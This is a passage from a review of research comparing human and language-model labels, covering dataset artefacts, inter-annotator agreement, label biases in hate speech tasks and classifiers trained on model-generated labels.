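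Each row shows one classifier's accuracy on four test sets. The classifier trained on SNLI scores 16 points higher on GPT-4's text than on SNLI, and all three classifiers trained on model text do worst on SNLI. If a team switched from crowdworkers to GPT-4 for both training and testing text, accuracy would rise from 72% to 96%, although neither classifier can do the task at all.

The 16 points can't come from cleaner labels, since the researchers disagreed with 7.3% of SNLI's labels and 5.7% of GPT-4's. A simple calculation shows how artefacts could produce them. Suppose a classifier knows certain clues, which appear in a share s of the test hypotheses and always point to the right label, and that it guesses among the three labels on the rest. Its accuracy is then

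s + (1 − s)/3

The classifier scores 60% if the clues appear in 40% of hypotheses and 87% if they appear in 80%, even though it has learned nothing new. On this rough model, scores of 72% and 88% correspond to clues in 58% of SNLI's hypotheses and 82% of GPT-4's. A classifier benefits only from clues it has learned, which may be why the Mistral-trained one reaches only 72% on GPT-4's text. The clues can be very simple, since a Naive Bayes classifier restricted to SNLI's fifty most informative words also did better on GPT-4's text than on SNLI.

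The same effect could raise the scores of NLI models that read both sentences. The best model in the 2018 study scored 93.4% on easy pairs and 72.7% on hard ones, and about two thirds of SNLI's pairs were easy. If 90% of pairs were easy and the model's accuracy on each kind stayed the same, its overall score would rise from 86.5% to 91.3%. It is less certain how much real models depend on the clues. Proebsting and Poliak cite work by Srikanth and Rudinger showing that NLI models can do well without the premise but still use it when they have it.

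The hypotheses change along with the labels, so these figures are not training-label or test-label gaps as defined earlier. The sources also differed in what they wrote about. For example, the language models mentioned race and ethnicity much less often than the crowd workers did, though all the sources linked women with clothes and leisure and men with sport and work. All three models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

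### Newer models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran the closest repeat with recent models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses in two styles. For the first, they gave the models MultiNLI's instructions and some of its training pairs. For the second, they told the models to avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which every label matched.

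A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI's crowd-written text scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, 65.5% on 168 new model-written pairs in MultiNLI's style and 41.9% on 148 written to avoid clues to the label. A classifier trained on human text again did better on model-written text in the same style, even though the models were much newer. But the models had human examples to imitate, and discarding pairs that volunteers found doubtful may have left the more stereotyped ones. The low score on the second style is encouraging for developers, because changing the instructions removed most of the classifier's advantage over chance.

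Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether eight large language models could use the clues. They deleted every noun from the pairs and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. All eight kept more of it on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others (75% against 57% for OLMo 3 32B). When the researchers instead left only the nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models they tested kept more on the other pairs. The eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact pairs without the usual clues, so they can do the task without them. However, the two styles also differed in length, and most pairs had only one volunteer's label.

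Multiple-choice tests show a similar pattern. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, which takes questions from human examinations and where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. On a version of MMLU whose questions and options all came from a language model, it scored 61%. A classifier could score higher on MMLU-Pro by recognising which options a machine wrote, since the added ones are all wrong.

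Without any training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. This matters for *SEA-NLI (2026)*, a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, which reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29% and treats them as a sign of robustness because random guessing gives 33%. If the models it tested were not trained on its hypotheses, they could not have learned its particular clues. A low F1 can also come from a model that always gives the same answer. With three equally common labels, such a model gets 33% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 17%.

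*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language (2025)* reports an apparent exception, using older text generators. Classifiers trained on human-written scientific claims could often guess whether a claim was true without seeing the evidence, while those trained on generated claims did little better than chance on the human ones. This shows that the generated claims lacked the clues in the human claims, but they may have had others. The test covers only one cell of the cross-source table, training on generated text and testing on human text. The Mistral-trained classifier also did poorly on SNLI, at 51%, but reached 86% on Mistral's own text.

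### Safety labels and image files

Clues can also enter a dataset through the material its makers collect for each label. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks that test whether models notice danger in a picture. In a typical item, someone asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, and the photo shows either a rail yard from above, which is safe, or a spot on the track, which is not.

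On the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark, a rule that answers "unsafe" whenever the image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of 1,200 cases right, even though it ignores both the request and the content of the picture. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, at 88.4%. The rule works because the benchmark's makers took safe images from an existing photo collection and searched the web for unsafe ones, which tended to be larger. On 88 pairs with images of matching size, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92%.

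On the other five benchmarks, no such file-size rule exceeded 58.2%, but some labels could be inferred in other ways. In MOSSBench, all 300 items in one part are safe and all 244 in another are unsafe, so anyone who can tell the parts apart can label their items. In HoliSafe, the two items in a pair share an image and differ only in the request. Barrios and Barrios scored 14 open models by the chance that a model rates a random unsafe item as riskier than a random safe one, where 0.5 means guessing. Without the image, the best model scored 0.914 on HoliSafe, and seven of the 14 scored higher than they did with it. The request is a legitimate part of the task, but a high score on HoliSafe is poor evidence that a model can interpret the image.

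A clue in the files doesn't prove that a model used it. When Barrios and Barrios padded every MSSBench chat image to the same square size, the two models that best ranked scenes by risk lost only 0.013 and 0.006 on the same scale. The audit doesn't compare human annotators with language models, but the size rule shows that a strong artefact can arise without anyone writing text.

### Training on model-written text

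In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers trained on model-written text work on real text. Hypothesis-only tests, which measure how easy labels are to guess, don't show this. The study covered ten social-science tasks, including detecting politeness, condescension and offensive language in Danish. The researchers started with a tenth of the training data, labelled by people, and added either more human-labelled texts or new texts that GPT-4 or Llama 2 wrote to resemble the originals and match their labels. They then tested the classifiers on separate human-labelled texts.

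On tasks with two classes or with classes of similar size, the extra human data usually gave better or equal results. The model-written data did better on two tasks with many classes, some of them rare: nine social dimensions of language and thirteen emotions. Møller and colleagues credit this advantage to class balance, and it may have little to do with who wrote the text. They had the models write equal amounts for every class, while the added human data kept its natural imbalance, and macro-F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The design also changes the texts and the labels together, and the results are now mainly of historical interest because both models date from 2023.

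Later results depend on the kind of text. *So let's replace this phrase with insult... (2025)* compared training data for programs that rewrite toxic comments politely. The program trained on human data, which contained 390 different insults, did better than every program trained on model-written data. One newer model, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice the count of the most frequent term in the human data. In *RadAnnotate (2026)*, by contrast, classifiers that mark findings in radiology reports usually scored within one or two F1 points of each other, whether they trained on real reports or on the same number of synthetic ones. The remaining gaps were in categories with more varied wording. A language model's narrow vocabulary probably does less harm in a field where people also use a narrow one.

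## Comparisons in which people and models label the same texts

Having people and language models label the same texts removes the differences in wording that complicate the tests above. Researchers then usually check whether a model agrees with a person as often as a second person does. If a model agrees with a person on 70% of texts, that is poor when two people agree on 95% but good when they agree on only 70%.

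### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues compared labels made by people and by models on texts from 14 published studies. Thirteen of the studies appeared in leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. They chose the fourteenth, on whether UN debates present climate change as a security threat, as a hard case because the concept is probably rare in the text that models learn from.

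The researchers took one yes-or-no question and 100 random texts from each study. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the texts, as did three doctoral students, who were also the paper's authors. The students did not discuss hard texts, because discussion might have led them to an understanding that was not in the codebook and so not available to the models.

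The students agreed far more on some questions than on others. These are seven of the fourteen:

| What the annotator looks for | Krippendorff's alpha among the students | Average agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
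| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

On the seven clearer tasks, those with an alpha above 0.4, the students' average alpha with one another was 0.61. Every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same twelve models each averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with the students.

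Random human errors could explain why models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with each other. Suppose two people each mislabel a random 20% of texts. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of texts. A model that made no errors would agree with each of them on 80%. Careless coders also lower the level of agreement a model has to reach. If the two people mislabel 30% of texts, they agree on only 58%, and a model that makes random errors at the same rate would agree with each of them just as often.

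The students had no training or pilot round, both of which are standard in content analysis. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more often. They therefore compared the students' labels with the original labels in three of the studies, and found that the students disagreed with the original coders no more than with one another.

They also added three datasets with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. In one, the four original coders labeled nostalgic rhetoric and agreed with one another at an average alpha of 0.56. GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54. Another dataset sorts texts about political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 agreed with its original labels at 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.67, while the three students averaged 0.46. The models may have seen some of that dataset in training, since its creators published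 a description of it in 2015. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the main finding depends on three unusually poor coders.

### Trouble with the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues next tested whether models disagree with people more often on texts that people also disagree about. They set aside one of the three students at a time and called a text clear if the other two gave it the same label and ambiguous if they did not. On the clearer tasks, the models matched the set-aside student on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. On the other tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

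With only two possible labels, the third student's label decides the majority whenever the other two disagree. The 66% is therefore also the rate at which the models' labels matched the majority label of the three students on those texts, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Models also disagreed with one another more on these texts. If a share p of the models answers "yes", the Gini impurity is

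2p(1 − p)

The measure of disagreement among the models is zero when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It is 0.14 when one of thirteen models dissents and 0.26 when two do. On the clearer tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they split. The averages on the other tasks were almost the same, at 0.085 and 0.239.

To test whether subject experts could settle the disputed texts, the researchers recruited five political scientists who work on climate security and fiscal policy, the topics of two of the tasks. For each task, the experts labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The table gives the share of matching labels for pairs of annotators, including crowd workers who labelled the same texts.

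| Pair of annotators | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two students | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| An expert and a model | 90% | 56% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

Experts disagreed on the second group of texts as often as the students did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebook, and that a mismatch with a human label should not automatically count as a model's error. The claim about ambiguity is harder to establish than the claim about errors, because a text can be difficult for everyone and still have a right answer, as when a sarcastic remark depends on an event that most readers have forgotten. Agreement rates look the same for such texts as for ambiguous ones. The experts' disagreement makes missing knowledge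 a less likely cause, but 40 texts from two tasks are too few to rule it out.

The 165 crowd workers, all in the United States, each labelled 20 texts from one task with the same codebook. Across all 14 tasks, they agreed with the students less than the models did. They disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the models, by 0.14 in Gini impurity, and on texts that divided the students, by 0.10. But in the two tasks with experts, pairs of crowd workers agreed on only 60% of the texts that everyone else found easy, and inattention is a more likely cause of this than ambiguity. A claim that a model is as good as a human annotator therefore means little unless the study specifies which humans it used.

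### A clearer codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether replacing vague rules with better ones would reduce disagreement on the task about an adversary's domestic politics. Their new codebook had fuller definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The students and the models then labelled the same 100 texts again.

Agreement among the students (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

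The students wrote the new rules themselves, so part of their gain could have come from working through the problem together. The models had only the written rules, so this can't explain their gain. The experiment covers only one task, though, and higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a codebook telling annotators to count a keyword would produce near-perfect agreement but usually fail to measure the concept.

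### What equal agreement can hide

The title of the paper calls annotation by people and models "observationally equivalent". This would reassure a developer who plans to train a classifier only if people and models also erred in the same direction, which neither of the paper's two main tests requires. In the following invented example, two people and a model label 100 comments.

| Number of comments | Person 1 | Person 2 | Model |
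|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | hostile | hostile | hostile |
| 5 | hostile | not hostile | hostile |
| 5 | not hostile | hostile | hostile |
| 5 | not hostile | not hostile | hostile |
| 70 | not hostile | not hostile | not hostile |
| Total marked hostile | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The two people disagree on ten comments. The model also disagrees with each person on ten, so all three pairs match on 90% of comments. But alpha is 0.69 between the two people and 0.73 between the model and either of them, which makes the model look slightly better than a second person. Alpha is higher for the model because its extra "hostile" labels make that label less rare, which increases the disagreement expected by chance.

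The model also passes the test of disagreeing with people mainly where they disagree with each other. It differs from Person 1 on half of the ten comments that the two people label differently, but on only 6% of the other ninety. Person 1 is stricter than Person 2 on five comments and more lenient on five, so their differences cancel out. But whenever the model disagrees with either person, it is stricter, and it labels 50% more comments as hostile than either of them does.

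A classifier trained on the model's labels could learn this tendency because it follows a pattern. Agreement rates, alpha and Gini impurity do not measure the direction of a disagreement, so a researcher has to check for a lean separately by comparing how often each source uses each label. That comparison can still miss a lean, because if a model marks more comments about football as hostile than people do, and fewer about religion, the totals may be equal.

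The 14-task study is good evidence that recent models agree with attentive readers about as well as those readers agree with one another, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take priority on contested texts. It is weaker evidence that model and human labels are interchangeable. A smaller doubt is that GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks for the main tasks and was also one of the annotators, though the three datasets with independent codebooks partly address this. For contested texts, Nakamura and colleagues recommend calculating a range of possible results instead of choosing a single label.

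### Leans in hate speech labels

Other studies do count disagreements in each direction. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier benchmark that tests hate speech detectors on text that language models wrote about 34 identity groups, such as religions and nationalities. They compared the original benchmark's human labels with labels from GPT-5-mini.

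GPT-5-mini and people gave the same label to 86.4% of 7,838 texts. The model labelled 748 texts "hate" that people had labelled "non-hate", and did the reverse on 270. The two categories were similar in size, so the imbalance is not explained by one being rarer. The model disagreed with about 18% of the human "non-hate" labels and 7% of the "hate" labels.

The tendency to label more texts hateful than people do appeared again when the researchers generated new texts and labelled a sample of 900 by hand. GPT-5-mini gave the hateful label to 58 texts that the researchers had labelled non-hate, and the non-hate label to 19 that they had labelled hateful.

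Precision and recall contain the same information. Both are shares of the same number of correctly flagged texts, so dividing recall by precision gives

recall / precision = texts flagged by the model / texts flagged by people

On the original benchmark this ratio is 0.918 / 0.817, or 1.12, so GPT-5-mini flagged about 12% more texts than people did. On the new sample it is 0.919 / 0.785, or 1.17. The same calculation shows whether a model flagged more or fewer texts than people did in any study that publishes both figures, even if the paper doesn't mention a difference.

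The errors also varied with the subject of the text. GPT-5-mini's F1 on hate was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, but 0.96 for texts about Christians. An average can hide differences this large, and a classifier trained on these labels might learn to treat groups unequally. But F1 depends partly on how common hate is in each group of texts, so these figures don't prove that the model was stricter about some groups than others.

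Becker and colleagues accept some labelling error in order to get a much larger dataset. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but labelling more texts does not reduce a lean of nearly three to one. It is less clear how large the lean would be on ordinary comments, because some of the benchmark's texts are strange. The mismatch rate was 29% on texts by OPT, an old and often incoherent model, and 7% on texts by Vicuna. The counts also cannot show whether people were too lenient or the model too strict, because that requires a third standard to compare both against.

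### The model's own definition

A model may lean toward one label because it applies a different concept of hate from the people who made the dataset. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, studied this with nine language models and five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive text. The definitions behind such datasets differ. For example, "You are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game, where it disrupts play, but not as hate speech, because it doesn't attack a protected group.

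The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what a concept such as toxicity means, then measured how close the answer was to the dataset's official definition. Models whose explanations were closer labelled the texts more accurately. Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts were not positively related to accuracy once the researchers adjusted for differences between datasets. The link between explanations and accuracy is a correlation, so something else might make certain definitions both easier to reproduce and easier to apply. But it fits the idea that people and models sometimes disagree because they use the same name for different concepts.

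Casanova and colleagues took the texts that each model had mislabelled with a basic prompt and relabelled them using an improved prompt. This corrected 34.8% of the errors, but rarely those the model had made with high confidence.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the large gain from a clearer codebook in the political science experiment, because the two studies measure different things. The students relabelled their texts too, so both their labels and the models' could change to fit the new rules, whereas Casanova and colleagues kept the dataset's labels fixed and only the models' labels could change. Some of the "errors" that no prompt could correct may also be texts whose original human label was wrong or arbitrary, which would lower the correction rate. The correction rate also leaves out any correct labels that the new prompt made wrong, so it doesn't measure the overall change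 in accuracy.

In another test, the researchers deliberately gave models the wrong definition, such as a narrow definition of hate speech for a dataset about general toxicity. The models then labelled fewer texts toxic, and with a broader definition they labelled more. So the wording of a codebook can change how many texts a model flags, even if it doesn't correct most individual mistakes. A developer whose model flags 12% more texts than people do should try a narrower definition before concluding that the model is biased, and then check whether the right labels changed.

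### Labels that change with the annotator's supposed identity

The labels a model tends to favor can also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the definition. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 comments in Bangla from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students labeled each comment, and a majority vote decided which of six labels it received: five kinds of hateful content, such as violence or propaganda, and "not hateful". The researchers then asked 17 models to label the comments as an annotator with a stated identity, such as "female", and again as one with the opposite identity, "not female".

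For Qwen 2.5 7B, switching the identity between "female" and "not female" changed 0.86% of labels. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching between "journalist" and "not journalist" changed 31.45%. These were the smallest and largest changes, but they involve different identities, so they do not directly compare the two models.

Hasan and colleagues treat any change in the labels as evidence of bias. That seems too strict, because women and men may really judge some comments differently, and a model that plays a role well might reproduce the difference. But telling a model to be a journalist shouldn't change nearly a third of its labels when the comments and categories stay the same. The mismatch rate ignores the direction of the changes, so it shows instability and not a consistent lean towards more or fewer hate labels. Stable labels can also be inaccurate. Qwen's F1 against the students' labels was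 only about 41% for the "female" identity.

Accuracy was low partly because the categories overlap. It rose when the researchers merged or removed labels, and removing "offensive" helped most. The models were also older, from GPT-3.5 to o1, so current models may do much better. A more lasting warning is that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a label is right. Most models gave short reasons that closely resembled the students', even when they chose the wrong label, although the researchers acknowledge that their similarity measures give high scores too easily.

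### Human disagreement and model certainty

A model can match the majority of readers and still misrepresent how divided they are. Suppose 60% of readers would call a comment hostile. A model that answers "hostile" every time agrees with the majority, but its labels don't reflect the 40% who would disagree. Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a set of labels is, is 0.48 for the readers and zero for the model. A developer who wants soft labels needs a model whose uncertainty rises and falls with disagreement among readers.

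Disagreement among different models follows human disagreement fairly well. In the political science tasks, it was about three times as high on texts that divided the students, but still low. The thirteen models had an average Gini impurity of about 0.25 on those texts, while a two-to-one split among three people gives 0.44. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers picked those texts for the students' disagreement. On the texts picked for disagreement among models, pairs of models, students and experts agreed at similar rates, between 57% and 60%.

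A panel of models is therefore more useful for finding contested texts than for estimating what share of people would choose each label. The thirteen models learned from overlapping text, so their labels are not independent, and they may all give a label that many people would reject.

With a single model, a researcher can reword the prompt or run the same prompt several times to see whether the labels change. Nakamura and colleagues found that for most models, small changes in wording altered labels more often on texts the students disagreed about. Repeated runs also gave some indication of which texts these were, though how much depended on the model.

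A model's stated confidence is less reliable. Casanova and colleagues found that models were about as confident when working from a mismatched definition as from the right one. High confidence can mean that a text is easy for the model to label under the definition in use, but not that this is the researcher's definition or that most people would agree. If a developer sends only low-confidence texts to human reviewers, the reviewers may never see a whole class of confident mistakes.

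### Choosing between research proposals

Models matched human labels much less well on a task that requires expert judgement than on the tasks above, which involved sorting texts into categories. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests would miss. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Their preferences had to serve as gold labels because nobody had carried out the proposed research.

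At first the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher had made after the discussion and with strong confidence. For every other combination of stage and confidence, it was between 42% and 59%.

The recorded discussions show why people disagreed, which agreement coefficients can't show. According to Baig and colleagues, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of disagreements. In 23%, the two researchers made different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not resolve the other two kinds of disagreement.

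For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one person was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The gold label for each pair is that person's preference. They estimate that other researchers would match it 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate was 83%.

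The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Only the best, Claude Fable 5, did better than chance, and only narrowly, since the margin of error was about ten points either way. It scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum amount.

Errors in the gold labels don't explain the gap between 60% and 77%, and probably make it look smaller than it is. If one proposal in each pair is better, and researchers miss it independently and at the same rate, then two researchers who agree 77% of the time are each right about 87% of the time. A model scoring 60% against gold labels of that quality would be right about 64% of the time. The gap would then be 23 points instead of 17, because label errors reduce the difference in scores between good and bad judges. However, it is a strong assumption that one research idea is always better than the other.

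A consistent bias in the models' labels may explain part of the gap. Researchers and models received the same instructions, which included not judging a proposal by how well it answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it scored roughly 25% on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. That is well below chance, as would be expected if the model consistently applied a different standard. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those pairs. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pairs, but the models' use of the question is a plausible cause, since their written justifications also relied on it much more often when both proposals shared it.

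The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and then an hour to discuss them, while the models judged alone. One reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models' scores might come closer to the researchers' if the models could discuss each proposal and revise their scores, and the researchers might agree with one another more if they had a week for each proposal.

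The benchmark also measures whether a model can predict what researchers prefer, which may differ from whether it can recognise research that would succeed.

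## Experiments that change the source of the training labels

The training-label gap is the difference in score between a classifier trained on human labels and one trained on a language model's labels, when both are tested on the same human-labelled texts. Measuring this gap is a more direct test of how well a classifier learns from the model's labels than measuring the model's agreement with people, which does not show this. In the studies below, the effect of replacing human labels with model labels ranges from a loss of 37 points to a gain of more than 4.

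### GPT-4 labels for fourteen social science tasks

In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) ran an early test on 14 yes-or-no tasks from five social science articles, such as finding US Congress speeches about immigration or tweets that criticise a scientific paper. For each task, they took 1,000 texts that crowd workers, research assistants or experts had labelled for the original article, and had GPT-4 label them too. They trained three small language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on each set of labels and tested them on another 1,000 texts with human labels.

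The researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions from the original articles, with some changes. They compared its labels with human labels on 250 separate texts and clarified the prompt where the two differed. At first, for example, GPT-4 labeled any speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration.

The table gives median scores over the 14 tasks, all for the "yes" class.

| Classifier | Training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
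|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Human | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT | GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | Human | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | Human | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Pangakis and Wolken report a median F1 gap of 0.039 for BERT and call the two kinds of label comparable. The gap was about 0.10 for DistilBERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa, though RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn a task with either kind of label. On sentences about the past in party manifestos, RoBERTa scored zero with GPT-4's labels, while the other two classifiers reached 0.79 with the same labels.

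The medians also hide large differences between tasks. BERT was better at finding references to race or ethnicity in headlines and social media posts when trained on GPT-4's labels than on human labels (F1 of 0.64 against 0.56), but far worse at finding references to political groups (0.34 against 0.62). On the political task, training on GPT-4's labels raised its recall from 0.54 to 0.82 but lowered its precision from 0.71 to 0.21. These figures imply (dividing recall by precision) that it flagged almost four times as many texts as people had, compared with about three quarters as many when trained on human labels. GPT-4 itself flagged 2.6 times as many as people had, so the classifier exaggerated GPT-4's tendency to flag more texts than people did.

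A researcher on a small budget may have to choose between many model labels and a few human ones. BERT's median F1 was 0.59 when trained on 1,000 labels from GPT-4 and 0.34 when trained on 250 human labels.

Removing the texts that GPT-4 labeled inconsistently made almost no difference to BERT's F1. The researchers had GPT-4 label each text three times and dropped the texts on which its answers varied. Its labels for those texts were less accurate than the rest, but BERT's F1 was on average 0.004 lower without them. This fits the theory that scattered errors do little harm to a classifier. The filter does not remove errors that GPT-4 makes every time.

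### Labels a model may have memorised

Pangakis and Wolken took their datasets from password-protected archives because a language model may have been trained on a public dataset and its labels. It could recall a published label instead of applying the codebook. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a check for memorisation using GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. One of its questions contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it has very likely memorised the question.

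Memorised labels make the training-label gap look smaller than it would be on new text, so they can't explain a large gap. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of unfamiliar comments but has memorised the correct published labels for half of a dataset. It will mislabel only about 10% of that dataset, so a classifier trained on those labels will do better than one trained on the model's labels for new comments. The model may also repeat the original annotators' mistakes, which raises the classifier's score if the test labels contain similar mistakes.

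GPT-4 may well have been trained on some of the tweets and speeches in Pangakis and Wolken's study, but the labels were password-protected and not public. Even restricted datasets can leak through copies and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so later models may be trained on the labels even if GPT-4 was not.

Correcting a test set's labels is another way to check whether a model has memorised them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) covers the task of choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as "bank" meaning a riverside or an institution. Three lexicographers reviewed the suspicious items in a standard test set, and their decisions changed 211 published labels. A model that had memorised the published labels would lose points on these items after the correction.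 GPT-5.5 gained on 190 of them and lost on 5, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on memorised labels. However, language models helped choose which items the lexicographers reviewed, so an error that all the models had memorised was less likely to be reviewed.

### Small labelling models and unstable classifiers

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith tested labels from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which are much smaller than GPT-4. They trained RoBERTa on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets, using either the gold labels or one Qwen model's labels, and tested it on gold labels. They ran each experiment five times. The last column of the table gives the share of test texts that received the same answer in all five runs.

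| Dataset | Training labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same answer in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Gold | 93.8% | 93.8 | 90% |
| | Qwen 3B | 93.3% | 93.3 | 90% |
| | Qwen 7B | 93.0% | 92.9 | 87% |
| Product listings | Gold | 96.3% | 96.2 | 95% |
| | Qwen 3B | 66.1% | 66.6 | 70% |
| | Qwen 7B | 92.7% | 92.9 | 69% |
| Party manifestos | Gold | 83.6% | 79.4 | 82% |
| | Qwen 3B | 66.0% | 41.9 | 50% |
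| | Qwen 7B | 71.5% | 60.6 | 30% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | Gold | 91.1% | 75.2 | 89% |
| | Qwen 3B | 86.9% | 65.2 | 47% |
| | Qwen 7B | 83.9% | 56.5 | 77% |

The source of the labels hardly mattered for film reviews, where the classifier only had to tell praise from criticism. With labels from the 3B Qwen model, macro-F1 fell most on manifestos and product listings. With labels from the 7B model, it fell most on manifestos and tweets, the two datasets with rare classes. On the tweets, where hate speech is much rarer than offensive language, the 7B model's labels lowered accuracy by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the Qwen models and the classifiers trained on their labels did badly on the rare classes. The 7B model wasn't always the better annotator, since classifiers trained on its labels did worse on tweets than those trained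 on the 3B model's.

Training on Qwen's labels also made individual predictions less stable. On the manifestos, Krippendorff's alpha between the five runs was 0.84 with gold labels, 0.53 with the 3B model's labels and 0.44 with the 7B model's. Two researchers who followed the same procedure could therefore publish similar average scores even though their classifiers labelled many sentences differently.

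Lu and Smith attribute this instability to systematic errors in the labels, but their results for product listings don't fit that explanation well. A systematic error should recur in every run trained on those labels. With the 7B model's labels, each of the five runs got about 7% of products wrong, yet 31% of products received different answers in different runs. At least one run must be wrong about each of those products, which accounts for at least 31 of the roughly 36 errors the runs made per 100 products. At most about 1% of products can therefore have received the same wrong answer every time. Short training on a few thousand texts may have contributed to the instability.

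### Where the gold labels came from

Only some of Lu and Smith's gold labels record an annotator's judgement. The product categories came with listings scraped from Indian shopping sites, so they show where a shop filed an item. A shop might list a phone case under electronics, while a careful annotator would choose accessories. A classifier can learn this habit from the shop's labels but not from Qwen's. The film review labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, and the dataset leaves out middling ratings, which makes the remaining reviews easier to classify.

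The other two datasets do contain annotators' judgements. Crowd workers labelled the tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Experts labelled the manifesto sentences as concerning the past, the present or the future. (Lu and Smith's appendix describes these labels as 56 policy areas, but their prompt uses the three time periods, as does the study they cite for the data.) The large losses on these datasets are therefore better evidence about how people's labels differ from models' labels than the 30-point loss on product listings.

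### Replacing doubtful labels

Lu and Smith tried two ways of finding the 7B model's worst labels to replace with gold ones. One method measured the model's uncertainty about each text by the entropy of the probabilities it gave to the possible labels, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. They then replaced the labels of the most uncertain texts. Accuracy rose slightly on film reviews and fell on the other three datasets, although macro-F1 improved on manifestos and tweets.

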